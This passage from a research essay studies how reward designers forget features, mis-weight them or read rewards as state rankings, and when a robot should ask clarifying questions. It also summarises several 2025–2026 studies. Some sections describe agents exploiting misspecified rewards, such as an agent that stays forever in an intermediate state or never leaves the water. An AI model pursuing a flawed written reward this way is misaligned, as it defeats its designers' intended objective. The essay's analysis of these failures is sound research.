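Here $w^*$ is the intended objective and $\tilde w$ the written one. The designer recalls a set of features $z$, gives them weights $v$, and has certain environments $E$ in mind. They interpret the formal language in some way $\ell$, for example as a sum of rewards or as a ranking of states. The last factor is the probability of writing $\tilde w$ given all this. For a designer who understands that rewards add up, this factor can be the inverse reward design formula, with $v$ in place of $w^*$.

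Earlier studies suggest rough starting values:

| Stage | What goes wrong | First estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A feature that matters doesn't come to mind | 56% of such features | Students choosing an MBA programme |
| Weighting | The weight doesn't follow the feature's range | Weights make 34% of the required change, on average | Decision-analysis experiments |
| Reading | The designer ranks states | 83% of designers | Hungry Thirsty study |
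| Environments | The designer never tests a hard layout | 67% after one training run | Hungry Thirsty study |

These numbers come from different people doing different tasks, so multiplying them would not give a believable overall error rate. Nobody seems to have measured all four stages in the same designers.

The later stages also depend on details that people often fail to record. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step. Without these details, a method can't infer what the designer would have expected from a reward.

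A method also cannot assume that a designer who tested on difficult cases has covered the important ones. In He and Dragan's driving experiments, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a flaw that made the car crash. Choosing test environments by what they would reveal about the reward worked better than choosing them by how difficult they looked.

The main advantage of separating the stages is that the model can treat forgetting as a single event. For the designer who forgot the vase in five homes, inverse reward design gave a probability of about 1 in 38,000 that the vase mattered.

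Suppose instead that a designer who cares about the vase has a 56% chance of forgetting it in all five homes, and that someone who forgets it writes the same rewards as someone who doesn't care. The robot's estimate then falls from 50% to 38% after the first home, and only to 36% after the fifth.

Omissions may also cluster by category, though the evidence for this is weak. Suppose a designer thinks of fragile objects as a category 60% of the time and, when they do, remembers each fragile object that matters 73% of the time. The overall recall rate is 0.60 × 0.73 = 44%, as in the student study. But if the designer mentions a glass lamp, they were probably thinking about fragile objects, so the chance that they forgot a vase they care about falls from 56% to 27%.

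### What silence says about a feature

How much the recall stage matters depends on what the robot might do. Take a feature that the objective doesn't mention, with prior probability $p$ of mattering and omission rate $m$. If designers also mention a feature that doesn't matter with probability $f$, the earlier formula becomes

$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

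Let $p = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$, and compare two robots. The first assumes careful designers who name 95% of the features that matter ($m = 0.05$), so when a designer doesn't mention a feature, it infers a 5% chance that the feature matters. The second assumes forgetful designers and uses the students' omission rate of 56% ($m = 0.56$), so it infers a 37% chance.

Suppose that disturbing the feature gains the robot 1 but loses it 10 if the feature matters. For the robot that assumes careful designers, the average gain is $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, so it disturbs the feature. For the other robot, the average gain is $1 - 10 \times 0.37 = -2.7$, so it should at least leave the feature alone.

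Whether it should also ask depends on the cost of a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate what a question $q$ is worth by comparing the best decision after the answer with the best decision now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, $b_y$ its belief after answer $y$, and $V$ the expected value of the best action under that belief. The agent asks if the result is greater than the cost of the question. With a perfectly reliable answer, the two robots compare as follows:

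| | Assumes careful designers | Assumes forgetful designers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the feature matters | 5% | 37% |
| Best decision without asking | Disturb it, worth 0.5 | Leave it alone, worth 0 |
| Average value after asking | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| **Value of the question** | **0.45** | **0.63** |

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.5, the robot that assumes careful designers acts without asking, while the robot that assumes forgetful designers asks. Both should ask if the penalty is 0.3. Neither should ask if it is 0.7, and the robot that assumes forgetful designers then leaves the feature alone.

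In this example, a question is worth the most, 0.9, when the feature has a 10% chance of mattering, because the robot then has no reason to prefer either action. At 50%, the robot is far less certain whether the feature matters, but a question is worth only 0.5 because the robot would leave the feature alone without asking.

Wrong answers reduce the question's value more than one might expect. If 10% of answers are wrong, the question is worth only 0.31 to the robot that assumes careful designers and 0.23 to the robot that does not. A mistaken "no, that doesn't matter" can lead to the loss of 10, and this mistake is more common when the feature is more likely to matter. A cautious robot therefore needs questions that people can answer accurately.

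### Why the omission rate doesn't transfer

The robot doesn't need an exact omission rate. With the other numbers unchanged, it should stop disturbing unmentioned features once $m$ exceeds about 11%, and even the students' rate for their top five objectives was 28%. But the prior probability matters just as much. The MBA students ticked 13.6 of the 28 items on the master list as relevant, so $p = 0.5$ suits that list, which the researchers had filled with things applicants might want. Most objects in a kitchen are less likely to matter. If only one feature in ten matters, the students' overall omission rate leaves a 6% chance that an unmentioned feature matters, and the robot should go ahead unless asking takes little effort.

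The rate also depends on the task, including how finely the researchers divide the list and whether the designer starts from a blank page. People may write differently for different readers. The students listed their own wishes, while a designer writes for a machine and might leave out whatever seems obvious.

*The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) uses a method that could measure some of these differences for robots. Participants watch a demonstration and write the instruction they would give another person to achieve the same result. The researchers then classify what people state and measure how this changes with task complexity. Because the demonstration shows participants the objective, the method can show what they leave implicit, but not which of their own wishes they would forget.

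A method could also use different rates for different kinds of information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does something similar for software tasks. It measures which kinds of missing information do the most harm and which questions users can realistically answer, then trains a model to ask about harmful gaps that users can fill. Questions also score higher if they are specific to the task and the original request doesn't already answer them.

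### Ranking states or specifying return?

The reading stage needs a different calculation, because the designer has written something about every state and the method has to decide what the numbers mean. A simple approach mixes two models of the designer:

$$P(\tilde r \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \alpha\,P_{\text{rank}}(\tilde r \mid w^*) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{return}}(\tilde r \mid w^*, \tilde M)$$

$P_{\text{return}}$ is the inverse reward design formula for the training environment $\tilde M$. $P_{\text{rank}}$ gives higher probability to numbers that rank the states by how good the designer thinks it is to be in them. The mixing weight $\alpha$ is the share of designers who rank states.

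Take a reward like P23's, under which the agent in the hardest layout stays at the water and never eats. The designer wants either an agent that eats or one that merely avoids thirst, and both seem equally likely beforehand. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that designers would write this reward with the following probabilities:

| | Wants the agent to eat | Wants it only to avoid thirst |
|---|---|---|
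| Designer who adds up rewards | 5% | 50% |
| Designer who ranks states | 30% | 10% |

If $\alpha = 0$, the method gives only a 9% chance that the designer wants the agent to eat. The chance rises to 37% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 61% at $\alpha = 0.83$, the share of Hungry Thirsty participants who ranked states. The same written reward therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on $\alpha$, whose value we know from a single study.

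Researchers can't estimate $\alpha$ from written rewards alone, because different combinations of goal and mistake can produce the same reward. They would need rewards from many designers whose goals are known, in tasks where the two readings predict different numbers, and could then choose the $\alpha$ that makes the observed rewards most probable. The 30 Hungry Thirsty rewards are a start, but even if we knew how each participant had read the task, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. The data should also cover designers who write code instead of filling in a form.

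It may be enough to show an individual designer two whole runs, one in which the agent stays at the water and one in which it travels and eats, and ask which is better.

Some designers may do a little of both. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a written reward that blends the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ of being in a state, which includes the rewards expected later:

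$$\hat r = (1-\delta)\,r + \delta\,V_*$$

Even slight blending can provably produce the worst possible behaviour. In an example with three states, an agent spends a long time in a common state with no reward, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and starts again.

Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 100. Completing the cycle earns (100 − 1) / 102 = 0.97 per step. Because the goal comes next, being in the intermediate state is worth about 97 more than being in the common state. If the designer lets this value make up 3% of the written reward, the intermediate state earns 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.9 per step. The cycle now earns only 1.0 per step, so the agent stays in the intermediate state forever and loses 1 per step under the true reward.

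This example is extreme because it needs a goal that the agent can't revisit often and a valuable but unrewarding state where the agent can stay. But P23's agent had a similar opportunity at the water, so a small $\alpha$ doesn't guarantee little harm.

Comparisons between short clips could reproduce the designer's mistake, which is a good reason to show people whole runs. If people choose a clip because it ends in a promising position, but the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip, the method can learn the value of each state instead of its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens when each clip shows a single move from the same starting point.

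### Asking without asking too much

A kitchen contains hundreds of objects that no designer will mention. One possible objection to modeling what designers forget is that a robot would then ask its owner about all of them.

The value-of-information rule partly addresses this objection, because it gives a question no value if no answer would change what the robot does. For example, a robot that never passes near the bookshelf doesn't need to ask about it. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

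Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar rule on simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Their method proceeds in three steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The method simulates possible questions and answers, and estimates how much better the resulting plans would be.
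3. It asks the best question only if asking, after its cost, is worth more than acting now.

Without examples of other users, the method satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With such examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model trained specifically to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The examples probably explain much of the method's improvement over always asking. Knowing what other people tend to want may also replace some questions.

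The method also asked less often in a question-answering task where users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. A household robot could likewise ask less about which cup to use, since a wrong choice is easy to correct, but not about actions that might break a vase. Both tasks used simulated users, so the results don't show whether people would give equally useful answers.

Estimating the value of questions doesn't always reduce their number. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They measured how much of the user's attention each conversation took, counting a question as one unit and adding up to two more if it was hard to read or not worth asking. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation. The results, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

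| Rule for asking | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Value-of-information rule | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| The same limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The value-of-information rule did not reduce the demand on users' attention, and it slightly lowered the reward. This version may have done poorly because it estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs rather than how much it would improve the final decision. Simple limits reduced the demand on attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward. The review compared each proposed question with a record of what the user had already said, and blocked questions that the agent could answer for itself.

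A fixed limit on questions, however, treats all mistakes alike. Losing a few points of reward may be acceptable in customer service, but a robot that has used up its questions could still be about to break an object, and leaving it alone would be safer.

A robot that can ask only a few questions should ask about features the person probably neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* finds such features in demonstrations. When someone deliberately keeps a mug upright, its angle varies little across demonstrations, while features they neglect vary widely. Wide variation can also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot names it and asks for more demonstrations.

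In a study where 12 people gave three demonstrations per task, naming the feature led to better learned rewards than asking without guidance or showing the robot's current behaviour. The gain appeared only when the method assumed that people had focused on the named feature and reweighted the demonstrations accordingly. Without the reweighting, the additional demonstrations made the learned reward worse.

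*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have almost no weight. It then asks the person to compare pairs of runs that differ mainly in the neglected features, and can explain what to look at. In simulations, discarding the misleading estimates improved the result by 13.0% on average after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten.

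Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks, with and without each part of the method. The better starting estimates and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, which is encouraging given how much wrong answers lower the value of a question. However, the researchers told participants all four objectives and told the robot which feature had been neglected, whereas a robot in real use would sometimes ask about the wrong feature.

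A written objective provides no demonstrations to compare, so a method would have to base its questions on what the designer left out. If the designer wrote separate rewards for several homes, a weight that changed erratically from one reward to another might also indicate neglect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Explanations can also focus people too narrowly. In some of Merker and colleagues' simulations, performance rose quickly and then fell, because the robot learned about the neglected feature from the answers but not how to balance it against the others. One participant in the user study was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The coffee robot would have the same difficulty if it asked only whether the vase matters, because to choose a route it also needs to know whether the designer would wait eight more steps to protect the vase.
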